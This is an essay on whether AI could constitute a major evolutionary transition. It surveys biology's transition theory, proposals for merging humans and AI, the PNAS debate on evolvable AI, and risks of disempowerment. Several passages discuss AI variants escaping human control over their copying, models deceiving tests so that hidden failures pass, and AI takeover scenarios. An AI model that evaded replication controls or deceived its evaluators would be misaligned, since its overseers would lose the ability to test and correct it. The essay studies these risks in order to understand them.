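# Objections to treating AI as a major evolutionary transition

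## What the transitions frame is and how it came to be applied to AI

Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which biologists call eukaryotic. A complex cell has a nucleus, which holds most of its genes, and mitochondria, small bodies that supply it with energy. The first such cell came from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that had previously lived and multiplied separately. The early association was probably loose and may have been hostile. It eventually became permanent, and today a mitochondrion can copy itself only inside a cell.

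Biologists count this merger among the "major transitions", a few events in the history of life that changed how organisms pass on information or created a new level of organisation. Some of them now apply the same idea to AI, suggesting that humans and machines could merge and warning that AI could become an evolving lineage of its own. Other researchers look to past transitions for hints on how to make the parts of a system serve the whole. How well an objection works depends on which of these claims it addresses and on how one defines a transition.

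### Two definitions

The standard definition comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. It defines a major transition as a change in how living things store and transmit information. In many cases, a transition is also an event after which things that used to replicate independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole". The philosopher Samir Okasha, in a survey with the same main title, shows that the two parts of this definition yield different lists. The switch from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information and the origin of human language satisfy only the first part, because in neither case did free-living units join into a bigger one. The complex cell, the animal body and the honeybee colony satisfy the second.

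Okasha would define a major transition only as an event in which free-living units form a larger unit, and would drop changes in "the way" information is transmitted. He finds the idea of such changes too murky to work with, and thinks the events he would keep are similar enough to give a general theory some chance. In 2015, Szathmáry defended the two-part definition, arguing that the two kinds of change tend to occur together. For example, a body with many types of cell needs a way for a dividing cell to pass its type to its daughters, in addition to the genes that all the cells share.

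Biologists call the stricter kind a transition in individuality. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for it. The units must depend on each other so heavily that they can reproduce only together, and they must have so little conflict that one can treat the group as a single organism with a single interest. Many cooperative groups do not meet both conditions. Social aphids have little internal conflict but do not depend on each other enough, while bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on each other enough but have too much conflict. Honeybees meet both conditions, and the paper lists humans as meeting neither.

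The choice of definition matters a good deal for AI. A technology that stores and transmits information in a new way might meet the looser definition on that ground alone. The stricter one requires showing which units joined and that they no longer reproduce separately.

### Selection on the whole

Natural selection needs a Darwinian population, which is one whose members differ, pass their differences on to offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, applies these criteria to honeybees. Colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, and a daughter colony resembles its parent because the members of a colony descend from a single queen. So selection can work on colonies as well as on individual bees.

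The colony must meet these conditions too, even though the bees already do, because selection among parts adapts the parts, and what helps a part can ruin the whole. A cell that ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours for a while, and the result is a tumour. Selection can build features that serve the whole, including checks on such cells, only if wholes also differ, reproduce and pass on their differences. Rainey gives human society as an example of a group that does not meet these conditions. Societies differ, and one may expand and displace another, as grey squirrels displaced red squirrels in parts of Britain. But a society does not produce offspring that resemble it, as a hive does.

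How a group comes to meet the conditions depends on what it started from. The biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, which join related units of one kind (cells into a body), from egalitarian transitions, which join unlike partners (the archaeon and bacterium that formed the complex cell). Kinship explains much of the cooperation in fraternal transitions. By Hamilton's rule, which West and colleagues use, selection favours costly help when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper. In a clone *r* is 1, so selection favours help whenever *B* exceeds *C*. Between an archaeon and a bacterium *r* is effectively zero, so the condition becomes −*C* > 0, which no positive cost can satisfy.

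Partners of different kinds therefore need another way for helpers to benefit from helping. West and colleagues describe two. A host can reward useful partners and punish useless ones, as legumes do by giving more resources to the more cooperative bacteria in their roots. Or the partners can be inherited together. A microbe that hosts pass on to their young gains from every extra offspring the host has, so it benefits from helping the host. Rainey considers this joint inheritance the main thing an account of an egalitarian transition has to explain. In the fraternal case, the harder problem is how the group came to reproduce at all.

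Natural selection among groups cannot start until groups reproduce, so it cannot explain how they first gained that complex ability. Rainey's solution is that outside conditions can act as scaffolding, making groups vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves.

He illustrates it with a pond where cells in the water have used up most of the oxygen. Cells that reach the surface can thrive there if they hold on to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and collapses. A cell from a surviving mat then drifts over and founds a new mat on the empty reed. This amounts to a birth, and because the new mat grows from a single cell, it resembles the mat that cell came from. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so mats can differ. Selection now acts on mats as well as cells, even though the cells have no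 innate capacity for life as a body. A slow-growing type that uses its resources to make glue can do better in the long run than a fast-growing type, because its mats last longer before they sink. Given enough time, mats may evolve a life cycle of their own and stop needing the reeds.

### From cells to people to machines

The comparison of human society to an organism dates back at least to Herbert Spencer in the nineteenth century and was long in disrepute. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe its return over the past two decades in the language of transitions. Their article introduces a journal issue on whether humans have gone through a transition in individuality or are going through one now. Most contributors looked to the past, to early language or the beginnings of farming, while Rainey applied the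 question to the future and to AI. The editors, including Szathmáry, gave the last word to a sceptic, the biologist Daniel McShea, and called the field "still largely speculative".

Rainey does not expect people to form anything like a hive. Groups of unrelated people do not reliably produce new groups like themselves, and individuals would gain too much by breaking norms that require large sacrifices. He thinks a transition between humans and AI would be far easier, because it would be egalitarian and would mainly require that the two partners be passed down together. Phones already influence whom people meet and how they look after their health, which has some effect on survival and reproduction.

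Rainey proposes a rule of inheritance. A law requires everyone to have an AI device, and when someone has a child, the contents of the parent's device are copied onto a new device for the child. Devices come to differ because each learns from its owner. They cannot reproduce on their own, but the rule ensures that they are copied when their owners have children, without anything being built into human eggs or sperm. Children then receive their parents' genes along with algorithms shaped by their parents' lives, and pairings of human and AI that do well leave more pairings like themselves. The human and the AI together become the unit that varies and reproduces. The law plays the part of the reeds. Rainey expects selection to make people more and more dependent on their devices, until the partnership no longer needs the law.

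Rainey also goes into details that a mere analogy would not call for. He suggests that a child's AI might work better if copied from one parent rather than both, because mitochondria inherited from both parents would probably come into conflict. He expects humans to coevolve much faster with AI than with a tool such as a hammer. A hammer also affects its owner's fortunes and could in principle pass from parent to child under a similar rule, but it hardly learns from its owner or responds in real time. He worries that a government or a religious group might write its own aims into what children inherit.

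Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a different sort of AI, a single diffuse system spread across the world's institutions. It does not replicate, but it persists, learns from people and shapes them in turn. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of their idea, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information. The Santa Fe Institute, where Michael Hochberg is an external professor, summarises the suggestion as people becoming subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

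The strength of the claim has varied. In 2023 Rainey called transitions between humans and AI devices "imminently realizable". *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sorts the possibilities into three routes and says the composite itself would have to reproduce and have heredity. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the later article does not predict that such a transition will happen and only clarifies how one could recognise it.

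Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, make a claim that involves no merger. They think evolvable AI may emerge soon, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people choose which variants to copy and control the copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which variants copy themselves and no one chooses which persist. How close AI has come to the ecosystem scenario is disputed, including in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026). In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

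The warning rests on ordinary evolutionary biology. Replicators that compete for resources tend to evolve cheating and parasitism, even when they are very simple. They can do harm without great intelligence, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals. If control over copying is imperfect, selection favours variants that escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers kept control of their livestock because they never bred animals for cunning, but developers select AI for cognitive ability and may lose some control as a result. Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI replication to be central and complete.

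The meaning of "transition" has changed over time. Müller and his co-authors describe a shift in the units and substrates of evolution, which is closer to the part of the 1995 definition about information than to the part about units joining together. A biologist who accepts only Okasha's narrower sense could deny that such a takeover would be a major transition and still find it alarming.

Researchers can also borrow from the frame without forecasting a transition. Every past transition had to deal with conflict between the parts and the whole, and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, looks similar in at least some respects. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), by Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, is one source for the comparison. They write that transitions favour the "suppression or channelling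 of conflict", and they propose a mechanism for cases when no unit gains by cooperating alone but all would gain by switching together. A higher-level unit that controls what the lower ones experience can give them all a simple choice in which cooperation is the better option, so that they switch together. They cite machine-learning experiments in which a global agent shaped the incentives of a group of selfish learners, and conclude that a higher level can align incentives at a lower one.

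Their main aim is for AI agents to keep generating new data for one another to learn from, and so to become more capable. The lesson for alignment is a by-product. They also note that simple units are easier to control than intelligent ones. The biological evidence may not support control from above anyway. West and colleagues find that active repression of competition has played a fairly minor part at many key points, and that how a group forms matters more, because it determines how far the members' interests coincide from the start.

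An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. If AI systems cannot copy themselves without human help, Müller and his co-authors have to explain how the ecosystem scenario would begin, but Rainey's inheritance rule is unaffected, since it has people do the copying. Slow human generations are a problem for the inheritance rule but irrelevant to a lineage made up only of software. And someone who rejects both forecasts may still think that studying multicellular bodies can help us understand conflict between parts and whole.

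Most of the objections concern replication, time, the fate of the parts, or direction. Critics ask whether AI, or a human together with AI, reproduces with inherited differences, as selection requires. They ask whether selection would have time to act, given that a human generation takes decades and AI developers replace their models within months. They also ask what became of the units that joined in earlier transitions, and whether anyone should want the same for people. Finally, talk of a "next" transition raises the question of direction because it suggests a series that is heading somewhere. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) rejected that reading from the outset in *The major evolutionary transitions*. They saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no evidence that lineages in general do.

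## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for a transition

AI is easy to describe in Darwinian terms because developers release many models, the models differ, and a new model usually keeps much of what made the last one successful. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development will meet the standard conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. He expected selection to make AI systems selfish and domineering, as it has made many animals.

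The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet them, but in many breeds people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which produced meek and obedient animals. The outcome of selection depends on which variants get to reproduce, and the three conditions don't specify that.

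### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own go feral and are again subject to blind, undirected selection. By this criterion, present AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

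An AI system can be domesticated in this sense and still be dangerous, as AI weapons would be if an army selected them for lethality. The argument only rebuts the inference that AI will become selfish because it undergoes selection.

AI development also differs from textbook natural selection in how traits pass from one system to the next. An animal inherits from one or two parents, while a developer can borrow a good idea from any competitor, so lineages mix. A developer can also redesign a whole system at once, whereas natural selection mostly accumulates small changes. These are differences of degree. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and have still evolved resistance to antibiotics.

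The technologist Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, examines what the selection acts on. An organism has to survive to reproduce, so all its traits come from ancestors that survived. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Researchers then choose among architectures and training procedures by how well the resulting models perform. A system doesn't have to keep itself in existence to do well at any stage. Many AI products also combine several models for a single task and dissolve the combination afterwards, so it is often unclear what would count as the surviving organism.

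Some selection among whole models still happens after training, as companies build on the models that customers like and retire the others. Drexler accepts this and compares it to animal breeding. He expects it to favour systems that are good at pleasing people. This worries him because social media algorithms that maximise engagement have done harm by giving people what they seem to want.

Drexler may give too much weight to the fact that the training objective doesn't include survival. Natural selection has no objective either, and a trait spreads whenever it leads to more copies. The important claim is the factual one that a model currently gets more copies by being useful to the people who copy it. Drexler's argument therefore depends, like Boudry and Friederich's, on people staying in charge of copying.

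### The exchange over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw the same distinction under other names. Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication and their ecosystem scenario to blind selection. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 and set off an exchange of letters. Everyone involved agrees that AI reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. They disagree about whether breeding is safe and how far off the ecosystem scenario is.

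The paper's main argument against relying on domestication is that developers, unlike farmers, select for cognitive ability and so may erode their own control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his letter to PNAS, Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, which would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

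The example supports Boudry on motives, but the paper's argument is mostly about abilities. Playing chess better gives a program no new way to copy itself, but getting better at writing software and operating computers might. Developers select for those skills directly. If control over copying has gaps, a variant that gets through one leaves more copies whether or not it has any drive to escape. Boudry's reply works best against the idea that breeding for intelligence will by itself produce a rebellious AI.

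Another dispute concerns the number of breeders. Anyone can download and modify a model whose parameters are public, and the paper says, in a passage Boudry quotes, that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and an adversary for offensive capability. Boudry replies that domestication has usually been like this. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people choosing independently, and breeders with different tastes pull a population in different directions. An AI that somebody has made addictive resembles a cigarette, which is harmful because its manufacturer pursues profit.

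Boudry seems right that selection does not become blind just because there are many breeders. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous lineage has a harder job with thousands of breeders than with five.

In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues shifted the argument to testing. Developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception, whether it evolved or came from training, makes the problem worse because it gives a system leverage over people. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

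In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. That is true, but breeding this way sometimes had bad results. In an earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. On precaution, Boudry objects that avoiding a technology does harm too, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed from opposition to nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

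Boudry's argument that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone is harder to accept. He reasons that once the model is in use, whether the deception works has no effect on its future copies. But before release, a model that behaves well only under test is more likely to reach the public than one that fails openly. Boudry and Friederich considered a version of this problem, in which a selfish AI hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They found the argument close to circular, since it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and said that a Darwinian version would need the deceit to build up over many generations without the designers noticing. This is a fair objection to an evolutionary account of selfishness, but it does not help much with the testing problem, because a test that catches only visible faults will miss hidden ones whatever their origin.

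### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that carry out programming tasks on their own. As Boudry describes it, the system picks an agent from the archive, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tries the new version on two standard tests, one of fixing software bugs and one of coding challenges. An agent's scores largely determine whether the system uses it to produce further versions.

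The archive meets the minimal conditions for natural selection because the agents' code varies, new versions inherit the code that was left unchanged, and some agents leave more descendants than others. Unlike cattle, the agents can also become better at improving the next generation as they become better programmers, because producing a better agent is itself a programming task. The PNAS paper cites the system as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario.

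Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that select the agents. An agent succeeds by fixing the bugs its designers wanted fixed, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He contrasts them with Tierra, a much simpler system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Selection in Tierra is blind, because its designers set no goal for the programs. The programs evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, but they remained simple and stayed inside a closed environment.

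His argument about classification is the stronger one. But the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine measure programming skill, and by his own account an agent gets descendants mainly because of its skill. He argued for optimism in general on the grounds that people breed AI to be docile, and these tests do not select for docility. People can therefore have full control of selection without selecting for the trait that matters for safety.

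Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS, would replace the argument over labels with an inspection. They list five things to look for in an AI system:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit.
- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
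- Something selects among the variants, for example benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but Boudry denies that its agents reproduce by themselves in the open. From his point of view, a weakness of the list is that it treats a benchmark designed by people and success at evading people as the same kind of item. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and model components each system inherited. These records would give both sides better grounds for their arguments than intuition.

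### Who does the breeding

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, but add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For selection to begin, the copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on, and some lineages would have to outlast others over many rounds of copying without anyone choosing them. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection because they multiply without any source of variation.

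Drexler notes that AI systems increasingly help to design architectures, generate training data and evaluate other systems. The more of this work they do, the less clear it is that people are doing the selecting, as a breeder does.

Boudry and Friederich anticipated this. An AI that planned its own improvement would be using foresight, so the process would be no more blind than selective breeding by humans. They ask why a superintelligent system would leave its development to something as clumsy as natural selection. Drexler denies that a single entity is improving itself. He sees an accelerating development process, "with no persistent self", in which people and tools create and discard models.

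These are good reasons to doubt that AI-led research amounts to blind selection. They give less support to the expectation that AI will stay docile, which rested on the breeders being human and wanting docile products. If an AI chooses the tests and picks the winners, docility depends on whether it chooses as people would and whether its supervisors can tell. This risk would not be Darwinian, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly set non-Darwinian risks aside. A biologist could therefore agree with them that evolution is the wrong model for AI and still worry about AI.

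### Humans and AI as one unit

A population of AI agents evolving on its own would not count as a transition in individuality, because no separate units would have joined. A merger between AI and humans would be hard to fit under the stricter definition, which describes units that once reproduced separately, because AI has never done so.

Rainey tries to remove this obstacle in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In an autogenic transition, the new part originates inside the lineage that later absorbs it. Transmissible cancers show that a new lineage can at least begin this way. Certain tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils spread from one animal to another, and their cells have become separate evolving populations, though they remained harmful to their hosts. In some experiments with microbes, however, mutant cells that exploited a group went on to help it propagate. Most products of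 a lineage never become part of a new individual. Tools and language, for example, have greatly affected human evolution without merging with people into one.

Rainey describes three ways AI might meet the conditions for a transition. It could become a lasting infrastructure that coordinates human affairs but does not reproduce. It could form reproducing lineages that then enter partnerships with people. Or parents could pass AI on to their children, as under the inheritance rule he proposed in 2023.

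Rainey, the leading advocate of a human–AI transition, accepts that an AI infrastructure would not complete one. It would affect which people do well, but the composite of humans and AI would have no offspring, so selection could not shape it as a unit in the full sense. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description, which puts him close to his critics on the present state of AI. Developers retrain the models, and improvements accumulate from version to version, but the result is "persistence without descent".

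The other two routes would let composites reproduce, but each lacks something today. Partnerships with AI lineages require AI that reproduces by itself, which is also missing from the ecosystem scenario. For inherited AI, Rainey points out that families already hand down devices and set up children's accounts using their parents' data. He calls this cultural transmission, but it is a weak form of inheritance because a company can update everyone's software overnight. Such an update would wipe out many of the differences between one family's AI and another's, and selection among families with their AI requires those differences to last.

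### Societies, firms and reproduction

The composite could also be an organisation together with its AI. The closest evidence comes from a debate about human societies in general. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) argues that societies look unlike the products of earlier transitions, though he calls his judgements impressionistic and says what data would test them. Three of his reasons concern whether a society can be a unit of selection.

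Selection requires distinct units, but human groups overlap. A cell belongs to one body, while a person may belong to a family, a tennis club, an academic department and a school board, each with different members. McShea compares these overlapping groups to a box of chocolates that has started to melt. AI could make the problem worse. If competing firms all rely on the same model, that model is part of every firm and can't be used to tell them apart.

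He also distinguishes three ways to win under selection, which are lasting longer, growing bigger and leaving more offspring. An aspen variant that spreads across a hillside wins by growth. McShea argues that only reproduction produces complex adaptations at an appreciable rate, because it tests many variants at once. Human societies occasionally split or found colonies, but most of them probably leave no offspring, and they compete mainly by spreading and lasting. Rainey's AI infrastructure would be in much the same position. It might last a long time and improve a great deal, but the improvement would come from its developers and training, and little of it would come from selection among composites.

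Finally, McShea argues that human roles are reversible. A fireman occasionally becomes a piano player, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Biologists treat permanent specialisation as one sign that an ant colony or a body is an individual, and people show little of it.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, treats reproduction as the decisive issue. A group that does not reproduce as a whole is not a unit of selection, however cooperative it is. If any cohesive group counted as an individual, the theory would no longer explain how groups acquire adaptations, which was the reason for using it. Dependence does not make a group reproduce, since people in modern societies rely on one another for nearly everything and those societies have not produced offspring. The same would be true if people came to rely on AI for nearly everything.

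Nejad Kourki allows for the looser kind of major transition, and AI might qualify as one. But that would not imply that people and machines are becoming a single organism.

Rainey suggests that AI could offer a way around the reproduction problem. Firms already differ and compete, but they rarely produce new firms that resemble them, because training people and rebuilding an organisation somewhere else takes a lot of work. If a firm's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were stored in its AI, someone could copy the AI to a new site and hire new staff around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful descendants. Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, where AI agents work alongside people as colleagues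 and the agents' code carries the organisation's structure into each copy. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and they come from theoretical analysis rather than from observing firms.

The most promising answer to McShea and Nejad Kourki is that firms could found copies of themselves, which would supply the missing reproduction. This could also be fast, since a firm might found a hundred copies at once. The copies would inherit traits through software, but this would not matter to McShea, who does not require genetic inheritance. His other objections would still apply, because employees would have families outside the firm and could resign.

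Two further conditions may be harder to meet. First, a firm's descendants would have to keep resembling it more than they resemble its competitors. That is difficult when firms can buy the same AI and copy one another's methods, and Boudry and Friederich noticed the same mixing of lineages in AI development. Second, blind selection among the composites would begin only if they could found and finance their own successors. Franchise chains already copy a set of routines to new sites and hire local staff, but their head offices choose which sites to open and close. As long as owners make that choice, firms with copied AI would be domesticated too.

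## What transitions did to the units that joined, and what that implies for people

Past transitions give some idea of what might happen to the people in a composite of humans and AI if it began to reproduce as a unit, either as a family with its inherited devices or as a firm that founds copies of itself. By definition, the units that joined in those transitions lost the ability to reproduce separately. Their other losses, and how they happened, vary from case to case.

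### What the parts lost

The loss was simplest for genes. A cell copies all the genes on its chromosomes when it divides, so a gene normally reaches the next generation only along with the others. Some genes still gain an advantage over the rest. Transposons insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and meiotic drive genes get into more than the usual half of an animal's eggs or sperm. Cells have ways of limiting both, and Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts this control among the things that later allowed bodies to evolve without conflict.

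The mitochondrion lost far more. *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle* estimated what its free-living ancestor had by comparing 144 complete genomes to find protein families that complex cells seem to have got from that bacterium. It found 842 or 1,026, depending on how strict the test was. Both figures are minimums, because the method misses genes that have disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Today the mitochondria of most animals, including humans, have the same 37 genes, according to *The Effects of Rapid Mitochondrial Gene Loss on Organellar Proteomes*. Only 13 of them code for proteins.

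The mitochondrion still does complicated work, but mostly with proteins that it cannot make. According to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, human mitochondria contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and the cell makes nearly all of them from genes in the nucleus. Some of those genes moved there from the mitochondrion. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* explains that many other mitochondrial genes vanished early on because the host already had genes that did the same job. In most species, offspring get their mitochondria from only one parent, which limits conflict between mitochondrial genes and those in the nucleus.

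Only an animal's germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can have descendants in the next generation. A liver cell may divide, but its line ends when the body dies. This arrangement did not have to be enforced at first, because an early body was a clone grown from a single cell, and selection readily favours help among clones. Bourke concludes that conflict had no part in the origin of multicellular life. Conflict became a problem later, when larger bodies with more cell divisions accumulated more mutations and had to control cancer.

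The interests of insect workers are less closely aligned. If a queen mates with one male for life, her daughters' average relatedness to their siblings is one half, the same as it would be to their own offspring. A worker who gives up *c* offspring to add *b* siblings then benefits if ½*b* > ½*c*, or *b* > *c*. But in many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Workers often stop one another from reproducing this way, which biologists call policing. In some species the workers have no ovaries.

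Biologists disagree about how much conflict mattered. Jacobus Boomsma, whose theory Bourke reviews, thinks conflict had very little to do with the origin of major transitions and that policing came afterwards. Bourke thinks insect families had serious conflicts from the start, such as over which female would replace the founding queen. On either account, the cells and the insects were relatives, unlike people and AI. Predictions about a merger with AI therefore rest on a very small sample, because the closest precedents are the mitochondrion and a few similar cases, such as the chloroplast, which captures sunlight in plant cells.

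### Simpler parts

Losing genes or ovaries might be part of a broader pattern in which the parts of a successful whole become simpler. McShea (2002) tested this in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* by comparing cells in animals and land plants with protists, which are complex cells that mostly live on their own. A protist has to feed, move, defend itself and reproduce, and it needs parts for each task. A skin cell gets its food from the bloodstream and mainly has to hold on to its neighbours. If a part no longer does anything useful, selection for economy should tend to remove it.

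McShea counted the kinds of parts that appeared in published electron-microscope pictures and descriptions of cells. He assumed that all cells had a standard set, including mitochondria, unless a description said otherwise, and counted only the kinds beyond that set. His strict count covers parts that are physically separate from the rest of the cell. The broad count adds parts that differ from their surroundings in composition or shape, along with some doubtful cases. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, gives the averages:

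| Cells | Sample size | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal cells | 30 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Protists | 26 | 1.69 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates (close relatives of animals) | 5 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Chlorophytes (green algae related to land plants) | 10 | 1.40 | 3.90 |

On the broad count, protists have about twice as many extra kinds of parts as animal or plant cells, and the difference is statistically significant. The comparison with the closest relatives of animals is weaker because it rests on five samples, and on the strict count choanoflagellates have fewer kinds of parts than animal cells. The figures also depend on what microscopists chose to publish, and living relatives may differ from the ancestors.

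Evidence from colonies supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In colonies of bryozoans, which are small sea animals, each member has fewer kinds of parts when the members differ more from one another. Social insects with more castes tend to have smaller individuals, which probably also have fewer kinds of behaviour.

McShea has no direct evidence that economy caused the simplification, and he also suggests that simple parts are safer, because "autonomous parts are dangerous to the whole". Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues similarly write that clever members can threaten collective control as a group approaches a transition, and they note that specialised insect castes have reduced brains. Economy would remove only abilities that a part no longer uses, whereas control could also remove abilities that are still useful to the part but risky for the whole. A worker without ovaries fits both explanations,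 so examples like this cannot be used to decide between them.

### A success for the whole

All this makes transitions a doubtful model for alignment. A healthy body is a questionable ideal for people and AI working together, because its cells have so little conflict partly because most of them cannot live any other way. Biologists judge a transition by whether the whole reproduces and adapts as a unit. The complex cell meets that standard, even though the bacterium inside it lost most of its genes and any possibility of leaving. If people were the parts, a merger with AI could meet every biological test of a successful transition and still be a disaster for them. Alignment is supposed to protect people's interests, and low conflict doesn't show that those interests are protected if people have lost the ability to object.

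The bacterium that became the mitochondrion did extremely well in evolutionary terms. Its descendants live in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, and there is no reason to think a mitochondrion minds its situation. The case is alarming only when one imagines a person in the same position. So the objection depends on values from outside biology, and a critic still has to show that what happened to the bacterium corresponds to something people would lose.

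In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey also warns that people could end up in an "essential but subordinate role", like mitochondria, and that having created AI "would confer no protection". The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium that became mitochondria ended up under its control. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in charge, because selection among composites would favour whatever arrangement reproduced best, regardless of where the parts came from. If firms reproduced by copying their AI, for example, Rainey expects that they would choose, train and keep employees according to how well those employees complied with the AI's routines.

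This is a good argument against assuming that people would stay in charge because they came first. It does not show that AI would take over, and Rainey says only that people could be subordinated. Under his inheritance rule, an AI is copied only when its owner has a child, so in terms of reproduction it is the AI that resembles a mitochondrion. But Rainey is concerned with control, and an AI that guided how people chose partners and raised their children could have a great deal of control without ever copying itself.

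### Losing control without a transition

Rainey's warning applies only if composites reproduce and selection acts on them over many generations. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry without either assumption, and without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Competition makes the shift hard to resist, since a firm that keeps its human staff may lose to one that does not. The effects can also spread beyond the economy, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws.

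Most complex cells cannot live without mitochondria, so selection on cells keeps the mitochondria working. In Kulveit's scenario, by contrast, people lose influence because the economy can do without them, and there may then be little economic incentive to look after them. This could be even worse for people than becoming subordinate but essential, as mitochondria did.

Gradual disempowerment also requires fewer unusual events than a transition does, since no new kind of organism has to form. AI would have to become a good substitute for people in most roles, and laws and institutions would have to fail to make up for the influence people lost. Both conditions are open to dispute.

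Estep (2026) describes another gradual route in *Instrumental succession*. Theorists have long expected a powerful AI to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources in order to reach its goals. Estep observes that the people who control AI systems already do these things for them, by guarding them against interference, making them more capable and obtaining energy and computing power for them. As the systems improve, people let them make more of the important decisions.

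Estep recommends that humans continue to merge with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. This might work against the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a merged human would be harder to do without. But Rainey warns about exactly this step, so the terms of the merger would matter a great deal, especially who could change the AI and whether people could leave.

### Which side are the parts?

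These warnings treat people as the parts of a larger whole made of humans and AI. Alignment researchers can also use the comparison the other way round, with AI agents as the parts and a human-run organisation as the whole. The restrictions that transitions placed on the parts then look desirable, since a cautious engineer would want roughly that kind of agent, one that cannot copy itself, does one narrow job and has other agents watching it for cheating. When Müller and his co-authors call for complete human control over AI replication, they are asking for AI to be more like a mitochondrion in this respect. The objection that transitions are disastrous for the parts would apply here only if AI systems had interests that mattered morally.

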